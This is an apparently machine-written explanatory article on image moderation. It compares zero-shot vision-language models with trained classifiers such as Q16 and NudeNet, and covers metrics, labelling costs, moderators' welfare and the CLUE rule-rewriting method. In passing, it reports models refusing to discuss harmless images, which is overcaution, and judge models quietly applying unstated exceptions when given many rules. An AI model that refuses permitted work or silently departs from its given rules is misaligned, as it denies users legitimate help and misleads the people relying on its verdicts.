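# Zero-shot image moderation with vision-language models compared with trained safety classifiers

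## How image moderation classifiers work and how they are scored

Image moderation means deciding which pictures a service may show. Social networks moderate what their users upload, companies that run image generators moderate the output, and researchers moderate the image collections they use to train new models. There are too many images for people to review them all, so software makes at least the first decision.

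Image moderation takes an image and a policy, the full set of written rules that define which images are unsafe, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, ideally with the rules that the image breaks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, write the task as a function, $A(x, G) \to (s, R)$, which takes an image $x$ and a policy $G$ and returns a label $s$ and a list $R$ of the broken rules. Many working systems return only $s$, and many of those never receive $G$.

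Developers can build an image moderation classifier in two ways. The older way is to collect images labelled safe or unsafe and adjust a model's weights until its outputs match the labels, which produces a trained classifier. The policy enters the model only through the labels, so changing the policy generally requires different labels. The newer way starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input and writes text. The moderator gives the VLM written rules with each image and asks whether the image breaks them. A VLM that moderates images using written instructions alone is called a prompted model. Developers can also fine-tune a VLM on safety labels to produce a guard model, which counts as a trained classifier even though it also accepts text.

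Prompting is appealing because, as Wang and colleagues point out, labelling against long, intricate guidelines is slow and expensive, and the guidelines keep changing. But they also found that simply giving a VLM the rules produced unsatisfactory results.

### CLIP and the small classifiers

Most of the small classifiers that came before VLMs rest on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. The training pulled the embedding of every image towards the embedding of its own text and pushed it away from all the other texts in the batch.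 The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

After training, CLIP places images and texts in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". This lets CLIP classify images without further training. The user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP embeds the descriptions and picks the class whose description lies closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP used this way matched the accuracy of the ResNet-50 network without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set.

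Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, tested whether CLIP could also identify offensive images, using 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They first wrote the class descriptions by hand, in the form "This image is about something positive" or "negative". This did about as well as ordinary image networks whose last layer had been trained on the ratings. They then replaced the descriptions with one embedding per class, learned from the labels without changing CLIP. Accuracy passed 90% with 60 labelled images and reached 96.3% with the full training set of 1,506.

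The resulting classifier, Q16, uses a broad definition of "inappropriate", and its developers warn that it may mostly reflect the moral views of the raters. When they ran it on the 1.33 million images in ImageNet, it flagged 40,501, including 797 of gas masks and 397 of spiders. They had deliberately set it to over-flag because a person was meant to check the results.

The other well-known small classifiers mainly detect nudity and sex. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how each one works. The safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion compares the CLIP embedding of each new image with the embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks the image if its embedding is too close to any of them. Its makers chose the concepts and thresholds in advance, so strictly it may not be a trained classifier, though the literature usually groups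 it with them.

LAION, the group behind a public collection of several billion image-text pairs, built its NSFW ("not safe for work") detector by training a small network on CLIP features. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the training data as about 682,000 images, most of them chosen because they lay near keywords such as "porn" or "neutral" in CLIP's embedding space. NudeNet's developers trained an image network called Xception from scratch, without CLIP, on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled images. The labels used to train a classifier therefore don't always come from a person looking at each image.

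These tools are years older than the current generation of VLMs, but researchers still often use them as baselines and to measure results. *InGuard* (2026) describes all four as widely deployed. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses both NudeNet and Q16 to judge the output of image generators. The two are commonly paired because Q16 does not cover sexual content and NudeNet covers little else. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the bare CLIP method, matching images against written descriptions of toxic content to protect a VLM from harmful inputs. It reports a defence success rate of 66.9%, with 3.2% of harmless images wrongly flagged.

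### How a vision-language model arrives at a verdict

A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA, an open model that many moderation studies use, is a simple example. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) explains that CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and a small projection layer converts each feature into a vector the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the words of the prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two stages of training. Developers first train only the projection layer, on captioned images. Then they tune the projection layer and part of the language model on instructions paired with good responses, many of which GPT-4 wrote.

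Like any language model, the model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has written so far. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) writes this probability as $p(z^{(n)} \mid z^{(<n)}, x_v, x_t)$, where $x_v$ is the visual input and $x_t$ the text. In the simplest setting, the model picks the most probable token and repeats the process until it produces a stop signal.

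This procedure does not guarantee a verdict, so the model's text has to be converted into one. The simplest method is to ask for a one-word answer. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) asks LLaVA whether an image contains nudity or a sexual act and tells it to answer only YES or NO. Qu and colleagues let their VLMs answer more freely and trained a second, smaller language model to classify the answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Other systems compute a score for "yes" from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of using the written answer.

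Some models refuse to discuss the images a moderator most wants to catch, so scoring needs a rule for refusals. Both *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* and Qu and colleagues count a refusal as "unsafe". That is a sensible guess, but it means every refusal on a harmless image counts as a false positive.

### What "zero-shot" means

A moderator is zero-shot if its model was given no labelled examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. The term refers only to safety labels for this task. A VLM has still been pretrained on large amounts of human text and images, and has usually had general safety training as well. Both shape what it treats as unsafe before it is given any rules.

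Qu and colleagues gave each VLM three prompts: one that only asked for "safe" or "unsafe", one that added their definitions of unsafe content, and one that also told the model to forget its own definition and follow theirs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, reached an F1 (a combined score for missed and wrongly flagged images, where 1 is best) of 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third. The first score depends on how closely OpenAI's notion of "unsafe" matched the benchmark's, as well as on how well the model recognizes what is in an image. Even with the third prompt, the model may still have applied rules other than the ones it was given.

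### Counting the errors

Suppose that people have labelled 100 images, 20 of them unsafe, and that a classifier flags 24 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a classifier checks 100 images, 20 of them unsafe, and flags 16 of the unsafe images and 8 of the safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe images it flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe images it flags, is 8 of 80, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, is 16 of 24, or 67%. The first version of LAION's detector, which used an ordinary image network instead of CLIP, had a recall of 96.45% and a false positive rate of 7.96% on a hand-checked test set.

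Most classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an image counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but cannot reduce either. Precision depends on the threshold and on prevalence, which is the share of unsafe images in the stream.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the table it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

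where $TP$ is the number of unsafe images flagged (16), $FP$ the number of safe images flagged (8) and $FN$ the number of unsafe images missed (4). That gives 32/44, or 0.73. The 72 safe images that the classifier correctly let through appear nowhere in the formula. One odd consequence, which the documentation of the software library scikit-learn notes, is that a classifier which correctly passes a set of entirely safe images gets an F1 of 0 by default.

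The F1 score from flagging every image also depends on the share of images that are unsafe. Flagging all 100 images in the example scores 0.33, while flagging everything in UnsafeBench, which contains 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe images, would score about 0.57. Qu and colleagues report overall scores slightly below that baseline for two open VLMs of the period, 0.549 for LLaVA and 0.559 for InstructBLIP. GPT-4V's 0.709 is clearly above it. Q16 and NudeNet together reached 0.665 on the categories they cover, but that is a different set of images, so the score is not strictly comparable.

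The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured an F1 of 76.68% for Google's guard model ShieldGemma-2 on the sexual images in UnsafeBench, while the model's developers had reported 64.2%. Possible reasons are differences in the threshold, the wording of the prompt and the selection of images. A gap of a few points between two papers therefore means little unless the set-ups match.

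Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88% in the example. It is a poor guide when unsafe images are rare, because a classifier that flags nothing would still be right on most images, including 80 of the 100 in the example. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7% of a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky were unsafe, so the same classifier would be right on 97.3% of that sample.

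Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the recall on each class, as scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines it. For moderation, this is the average of the share of unsafe images flagged and the share of safe images let through. The classifier in the table gets (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%. The one that flags nothing gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, because it catches none of the unsafe images and passes all the safe ones. Flagging everything also gives 50%, as does flipping a coin, on average. A balanced accuracy of 60% is therefore only 10 percentage points better than chance.

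### Agreement between judges

All these scores treat the human labels as the truth. To check how far the labels deserve it, researchers have several people label the same images and compute a kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judges labelled independently, each at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Cohen's kappa is the version for two judges, one of which can be a classifier. In the table, the classifier and the human labels agree on 88 images. By chance, both labels would be "unsafe" for 0.20 × 0.24 of the images and "safe" for 0.80 × 0.76, so $p_e$ is 0.656 and kappa is 0.65. The classifier that flags nothing agrees with the human labels on 80% of the images but has a kappa of 0.

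In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 AI-generated images with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the settled labels on 59.0% of the images, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, matched them on 89.2%. These percentages are raw agreement, which, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance. The filter may have scored low partly because it focuses narrowly on sexual content.

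Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. It takes $p_o$ as the share of agreeing pairs of judges, averaged over the images, and computes $p_e$ from the overall frequency of each label. Say three judges label 100 images, all agree on 85 of them (15 unsafe, 70 safe), and split two to one for "safe" on the other 15. On a split image, only one of the three pairs agrees, so $p_o$ is 0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90. A fifth of all votes are "unsafe", so $p_e$ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.69.

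When one label is very rare, either kappa can be low even when the judges almost always agree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme case from health care. Eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. A kappa from a set with few unsafe images should therefore be reported with the raw agreement.

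Agreement between UnsafeBench's labellers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. This is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) on the usual scale, which is reproduced in *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*. Three of the benchmark's own authors labelled the images using written definitions, and a majority vote decided the label when the first two disagreed. Some of a classifier's apparent errors on UnsafeBench are therefore probably on images that the labellers disagreed about.

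## What labelled images cost, and which labels prompting still needs

A prompted model requires no labelled training images, which avoids the large and often unpleasant job of labelling them. UnsafeBench illustrates that job on a fairly small scale.

Qu and colleagues took their definition of "unsafe" from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, which has 11 categories, including hate, violence and spam. They turned the definitions into keywords and had a language model suggest more. They used the resulting 158 keywords to search LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, and collected 12,932 images.

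Two of the paper's authors independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or "not applicable", and a third voted when they disagreed. The team then gave each unsafe image a category, choosing the predominant one if the image broke several rules.

They discarded 2,786 images as not applicable, mostly because they were too blurry or garbled to judge. That was 29% of the AI-generated images and 13% of the ones from the web. The first two labellers made 25,864 judgements in total, more than six for each of the 4,048 images that ended up labelled unsafe, even though the keywords were meant to find such images.

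### Time and pay

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that commercial moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision. At that pace, those 25,864 judgements would take between 72 and 216 hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from Communications Workers of America, reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers. At that wage, the judgements would cost roughly $1,100 to $3,200.

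So wages alone are not much of an obstacle for a set of this size, but they matter more for large training sets. On the same assumptions, two judgements on each of the roughly 682,000 images behind LAION's NSFW detector would cost about $57,000 to $170,000 in wages, before recruitment, training or quality checks. LAION mostly relied on keyword similarity instead.

The $15 figure probably overstates what many labellers earn for their time. Two thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who was paid for the median 29 hours and waited three more without pay would earn about $13.60 an hour. A union and the advocacy group TechEquity ran the survey, and it covers many kinds of data work, so it is only a rough guide to the price of labelling images.

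Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described outsourced workers whose job was to make ChatGPT less toxic. Windows Central's summary of that investigation, *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, adds that their employer, Sama, later took on labelling explicit images for OpenAI, then withdrew over legal concerns.

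Poor working conditions probably affect the labels too. In the US survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately.

### Exposure to disturbing images

Labelling unsafe images means looking at them, so Qu and colleagues did all the labelling themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. That is feasible for 13,000 images but not for a training set fifty times larger.

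Most evidence on harm concerns commercial content moderators, who may do this work for years. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often.

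The high response rate makes this survey more reliable than earlier ones, which recruited anonymously online and may have attracted people who were already distressed. In one of those, 34.6% of respondents were in the moderate-to-severe range. But the new survey was conducted only once and had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the content caused the distress. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support also said the move had improved their wellbeing.

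Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) report less worrying results in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. They followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that offered them resilience training. Average secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering) barely changed over about a year, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0.

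These results are hard to interpret. All the researchers work for TaskUs, which screens applicants for psychological risk, and the study had no untrained comparison group. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, and those 131 had started with lower stress and burnout than the group as a whole. The training may have helped, or the people who were coping badly may have dropped out.

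Thirty former moderators of Meta's platforms in Kenya are suing for 3.6 billion shillings over alleged trauma and exploitation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, covers similar complaints from Nairobi. In Barcelona, a Meta contractor cut 2,062 jobs in 2025, and The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) presents the Barcelona moderators' work as training for AI. If so, the moderators were producing training labels through the same exposure to harmful content that kept the platforms clean.

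Companies can reduce moderators' exposure to harmful images without giving up human labels. Some alter the images before moderators see them. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) evaluated this approach in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient.

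### Disagreement between labellers

UnsafeBench's labels have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 overall, with little difference between web images (0.49) and AI-generated ones (0.46). *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 for ModerationBench, its set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. These two figures are not enough to conclude that the Bluesky labels are much better.

Part of the problem is that the two statistics calculate chance agreement differently. The usual version of Fleiss' kappa also assumes the same number of judges for every image, but UnsafeBench's third labeller judged only disputed images. The UnsafeBench labellers had a third option, "not applicable", which gave them another way to disagree.

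The choice of material probably matters more. ModerationBench combines four sets of 1,000 posts, and two annotators found some sets much easier than others:

| Set of 1,000 posts | Disagreements | Finally labelled unsafe | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 31 | 2.7% | 0.41 |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 163 | 83.7% | 0.40 |
| Unlabelled posts that resemble those | 120 | 34.6% | 0.73 |
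| Posts from verified organizations | 0 | 0.0% | undefined |
| All 4,000 | 314 | 30.3% | 0.81 |

The kappas in the table are rough estimates from the published counts. They assume that each annotator marked about the same share of posts unsafe as in the final labels. For all 4,000 posts, this method reproduces the reported kappa almost exactly, but for two of the individual sets it gives about 0.4, slightly below UnsafeBench's. Much of the high overall kappa seems to come from combining harmless posts by news outlets and universities with posts that are mostly clear violations.

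The Bluesky annotators labelled 100 posts as a pilot, went through every disagreement, and wrote a shared codebook with rules for edge cases such as artistic nudity and figurative violent language. This probably helped, but it didn't settle the hardest cases. Two of the paper's authors reviewed posts that two VLMs had labelled differently and judged which model had decided better. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.27), so such posts may have no correct label.

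Prompting keeps this disagreement out of training but not out of testing.

### Long policies that change

Labellers have to learn a policy before they can apply it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Reading Meta's once would take an hour and three quarters at 250 words a minute.

The Bluesky figure is partly a reconstruction. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers produced 1,198 of the words counted with the help of an AI model, working mainly from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky uses. The real internal rules could be longer or shorter.

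There is little evidence on how often policies change. Wang and colleagues cite frequent rule changes as a reason to avoid training labels but give no count of them. UnsafeBench reports one dated change, OpenAI's update to the DALL·E policy in January 2024, the same year the benchmark came out. Qu and colleagues note that the new version still covers the main categories, so a revision does not necessarily make all the old labels useless.

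The amount of relabelling depends on how the policy changed. If a platform starts to allow something, someone has to recheck the images labelled unsafe because of it. If it bans something new, the violations will be among the images labelled safe, and someone may have to go through all of them, which in UnsafeBench means 6,098 images.

Recording only one category per image makes labels harder to reuse when the rules change. Suppose an image shows both violence and nudity, and the labellers filed it only under violence. If the platform then relaxed its rules on violence, it could not tell from the label whether the image still broke the rule on nudity. Recording every broken rule takes longer at first but may save work later.

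With a prompted model, the moderator can put the new rules in the prompt. This removes the need for new training labels, but it doesn't show that the model applies the rules correctly.

### The labels that remain

Wang and colleagues describe their method, CLUE, as working "without human labeling". That is true of training, since CLUE queries ready-made VLMs, but they still needed labelled images to measure how well it worked.

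The researchers made about 1,400 images with an image generator. For each of 14 rules, they requested pictures that broke the rule and pictures that came close to breaking it, then filtered out poor images and ones that did not match the request. The labels come mainly from the requests, which is much cheaper than having several people vote on every image. But such a set contains only what an image generator can draw and what its users think to ask for, so real uploads may be quite different.

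Testing thresholds also takes labelled images. One of CLUE's thresholds determines which rules are relevant enough to an image to check. On the labelled set, the default setting kept 96.6% of the rules that images had broken, while skipping 67% of all rules. Wang and colleagues say that the thresholds for CLUE's verdicts need no tuning for different VLMs, but checking whether that holds for another policy would again take labelled images.

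Testing for bias requires more than a verdict on each image. To compare false positive rates between groups of people, for example, a tester needs safe images from each group and a label for each image's group. The ModerationBench team did not attempt such a test. They point out that unequal treatment could affect the people who post or the people their posts target, and testing for each would require different group labels.

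A team that runs a prompted model therefore still needs several sets of labels:

| Labels | Purpose | When to renew them |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | Choosing thresholds and the wording of the prompt | When the policy changes or new kinds of image appear |
| Test set | Measuring recall and the false positive rate | In the same cases, and once the team has used the set to choose between versions |
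| Group labels | Comparing error rates between groups of people | When the policy or the mix of users changes |
| Recent sample of live images | Estimating prevalence and checking that error rates have not drifted | At regular intervals |

The development and test sets have to be separate. If a team tries ten prompts on its test images and keeps the best one, that prompt's score will tend to be too high, because it may have scored best partly by luck. A new model doesn't make the labels out of date, because each label records what the policy implies about an image. The team can run the new model on the same images.

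A test set can be much smaller than a training set, though how much smaller depends on how rare unsafe images are. Its labels need more care, because a classifier can often learn from thousands of labels even if some are wrong, but each wrong test label can make a correct verdict look like an error or hide a real one. The Bluesky annotators initially disagreed on about 8% of posts. If that many test labels were in doubt, a gap of two or three percentage points between moderators would be hard to interpret.

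Some people still have to look at the test images, even if a model labels the training images. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts to train a smaller, faster model, which could work well. But if CLUE also supplied the test labels, the test would only measure how closely the smaller model's verdicts matched CLUE's, including where CLUE was wrong.

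## Writing rules a model can apply

A prompted model has to infer a platform's policy from the wording of its prompt. A rule such as "no sexual images" leaves unclear whether a bikini, a kiss, or a nude in a museum counts. A new human moderator could ask a colleague, but the model relies on whatever its training taught it about sexual images.

Without written rules, a model's judgments can be far from what the policy's writers wanted. Wang and colleagues gave a large open VLM, InternVL2-76B, no rules and asked whether each image showed something "not appropriate for public viewing". It flagged every image that broke their rule on fatal-looking injuries, but only 6% of those that broke their rule on spread legs in swimwear and none that broke their rule against kissing with teeth exposed. The model may have recognized what was in the images it missed but not flagged them because the prompt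 didn't include those rules.

Vague rules also make models disagree with each other. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and asked whether chatbot replies complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the replies. Principles such as "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" are vaguer than most image rules, so the same rates probably don't apply to images.

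### Making rules objective

Wang and colleagues rewrite each rule so that it depends on things anyone can see in the image. They ask a language model to explain how objective the rule is, score it from 1 to 10, and revise it until it scores at least 9. They didn't require a 10 because perfect objectivity is hard to achieve. People can then adjust the important parameters, such as the size of an angle.

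Seven of the 14 rules in their original policy scored below 9. Four of them changed as follows, and each new version scored 9:

| Original rule | Score | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| No people in swimwear or underwear with legs spread "in a suggestive way" | 6 | No people in swimwear or underwear with legs spread "by an angle exceeding 90 degrees" |
| No bending over "in a way that accentuates the buttocks" | 7 | No bending at the waist with the buttocks level with the torso or higher |
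| Nobody lying on a bed next to someone | 7 | No two people lying on a bed and touching |
| No bloody injuries that "appear shocking" and seem likely to cause imminent death | 7 | No bloody injuries that indicate imminent death, judging by their severity |

The first rewrite replaces an impression with something measurable. The last still requires a medical judgement, so a score of 9 does not guarantee that a rule is objective. The scores are also a little noisy. The rule against showing people in a shower or bath scored 10 in the original policy and 9 in the new one, although the wording was identical. With a cut-off at 9, a one-point difference can decide whether a rule gets rewritten.

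Wang and colleagues tested the rewriting on the rule about spread legs, using 50 images they generated to break the rule and 50 they generated to be "borderline safe". Accuracy rose from 74% with "in a suggestive way" to 98% with "an angle exceeding 90 degrees". Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the choice of images may explain a good part of it.

The starting prompt for the violating images described a woman in swimwear or underwear with her legs spread by more than 90 degrees, which is almost exactly what the rewritten rule prohibits. The labels therefore show whether an image breaks the new rule, but the test also used them to score the model's decisions under the old rule. An image of a swimmer doing the splits to warm up breaks the new rule but arguably not the old one. If the model allowed such an image under the old rule, the test counted a reasonable decision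 as an error.

The safe images also look easier to classify than "borderline" suggests. The starting prompts described someone standing casually in swim trunks, someone in exercise clothes with their knees slightly apart, and someone sitting cross-legged in shorts. A language model then expanded these prompts, so the final images may have been more varied. But none of the starting prompts described a person in swimwear with their legs at 80 degrees, which would have tested whether the model could judge the angle.

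The result is good evidence that a VLM can apply a concrete visual condition to fairly clear cases, but weak evidence that the new rule is better than the old one at finding suggestive images, which the old rule was meant to do. To test that, people who don't know the prompts would have to label a varied set of images as suggestive or not, and the model's answers under each rule would have to be compared with those labels.

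### Splitting a rule into preconditions

Even an objective rule can be hard to apply if it combines several conditions. CLUE therefore splits each rule into preconditions, simple visible conditions that must all hold before an image breaks the rule. Wang and colleagues' main example is a ban on showing people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that seem to cause their imminent death. It becomes:

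1. People are visible OR animals are visible, AND
2. the body has suffered visible, bloody injuries, AND
3. the injuries seem to cause imminent death.

A photograph of a dog bleeding heavily from the neck meets all three conditions, and the OR means the image doesn't need to show a person. A man with a bleeding scraped knee meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the image is safe. An empty road with bloodstains fails the first condition.

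A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, splits each rule into preconditions after seeing two worked examples. It does this only once per rule, because CLUE uses the same preconditions for every image. CLUE then asks the VLM about each precondition separately and scores each answer.

Splitting a rule into preconditions has to preserve its logic. If a rule requires clothing to cover two areas, an image breaks it when either area is uncovered, so the "and" in the rule becomes an "or" in the preconditions. The conditions also have to refer to the same person. If a moderator asked separately whether someone is in swimwear and whether someone's legs are spread, two different people in a beach photograph could meet the two conditions. CLUE's rule on spread legs avoids this by keeping the clothing and the pose in one precondition.

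Splitting rules into preconditions raised accuracy from 82.7% to 87.4% for the VLM InternVL2-8B and from 82.2% to 86.2% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. Wang and colleagues also show an image on which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, misapplied the full rule in all ten attempts but judged the precondition correctly. These tests are from 2024, and newer models may need less help with complicated rules.

The price of splitting is that every extra AND is another chance to miss a violation. If a model detects each of three conditions 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it detects all three only

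$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

or 86% of the time. To get back to 95% overall, it would have to detect each condition about 98.3% of the time.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A dark or blurry photograph may hide both the blood and the severity of the injury, so several misses would fall on the same image. Recall would stay at 95% if all the misses coincided and fall to 85% if none did. The ANDs reduce false positives, because a safe image gets flagged only if the model wrongly accepts every condition the image fails. An OR makes false positives more likely. If a model wrongly detects people in 5% of empty scenes and, independently, animals in 5%, almost 10% of empty scenes will pass the first condition above.

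Wang and colleagues' results for single rules are consistent with this, though other parts of CLUE also affect them. With InternVL2-76B, CLUE's recall on the imminent-death rule was 92.5%, while the same model caught every violation when it got the whole policy in one prompt and answered directly. On the rule about spread legs, however, CLUE raised recall from 56% to 98%. Splitting seems to reduce recall slightly where the model already recognizes the violation, so it may be better to split only the rules that the model gets wrong when they are whole.

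### When a precise rule misses the point

The ban on two people touching on a bed is easy to apply and was presumably meant to catch sexual images. But it also covers a mother lying beside her toddler, and other rules would have to catch a couple having sex on a sofa.

CLUE detected every image in the test that broke this rule. Without any rules, InternVL2-76B flagged none of them as inappropriate for public viewing, possibly because most were harmless. The prompt for them was only "two people lying on a bed touching with each other". The starting prompts for the safe images described people touching on grass or lying on a bed without touching. None described a parent and child, and such an image would have counted as a violation anyway because the labels came from the rule. The test therefore can't show that the rule is wrong.

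Rewriting for consistency carries the same risk. He and colleagues had language models revise ambiguous principles until different readings of them led to the same verdicts. In one case, "must discourage and oppose" torture became "must not promote or condone" it, and the disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 means every reading gives the same verdict. The new version is much easier to apply to a reply containing a soup recipe, for example, which doesn't oppose torture but plainly doesn't promote it either. However, it also imposes a weaker duty. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

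Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, worry that platforms will gradually change their policies, coming to prefer rules that language models handle well over rules that serve their users. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, extend the worry to communities that moderate themselves. Volunteers there interpret rules according to local norms and revise them through discussion, and both practices could suffer if the rules have to suit a model. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

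Large platforms, though, already write black-and-white rules for their frontline reviewers, who mostly aren't allowed to use discretion (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025, *CoPE*). Replacing those reviewers with a prompted model that follows rules literally may not lose much. More is lost where human moderators are currently free to recognize the mother and toddler as harmless.

### Writing exceptions

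A rule that catches too much is usually fixed by adding an exception. Bluesky's guidelines forbid sharing graphic violence to shock or intimidate, but exempt professional combat sports, martial arts and clearly fictional or artistic violence. They also forbid animal abuse and animal fighting but permit hunting and fishing. In a chain of preconditions, an exception becomes an AND NOT, so the image breaks the rule if the preconditions hold and no exception applies.

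Exceptions, like rules, need visible cues. A model can easily recognize a boxing ring, but it can rarely confirm from an image that one person is the other's parent. A platform could exempt clothed adults and children lying together from the bed rule, but it would have to state that the exemption covers only that rule, because an image that sexualizes a child must never be allowed under it.

Models can also disagree about whether an exception applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared two VLMs on Bluesky posts. On some of the posts where they disagreed, one model applied the label "rude" and tended to cite the label's definition, while the other passed the post and tended to cite the exceptions. The two human reviewers agreed on the better decision for only 40% of these posts, so the exceptions were probably unclear to humans too.

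The placement of exceptions also matters. A system that checks one rule at a time, as CLUE does, will miss an exception written elsewhere in the policy unless someone copies it into the rule. Putting the whole policy in one prompt avoids that problem but can make a model more lenient. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six language models judge 500 chatbot conversations against rules simplified from OpenAI's specification for its models. They compared each model's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on the same rules one by one. With two rules, the results conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57, they conflicted in 40–80%, almost always because the model was more lenient when it saw the rules together.

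This suggests that a model may apply exceptions that aren't in the rules, without saying so, when it sees many rules at once. The conversations had no agreed labels, so the result doesn't show which verdicts were right, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for images. Telling the models to go through every rule in turn helped three of the six and made two worse. Two rewritten rulesets that spelled out priorities and exemptions worked better, though Liao and colleagues tried them on only one model. They resolved the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and created a new one in 4.0%.

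### From a policy document to a prompt

Palla and colleagues at Spotify call moderation by prompting "policy-as-prompt". They note that a large set of labels can average out individual misunderstandings of a policy, but a prompt must convey every nuance by itself.

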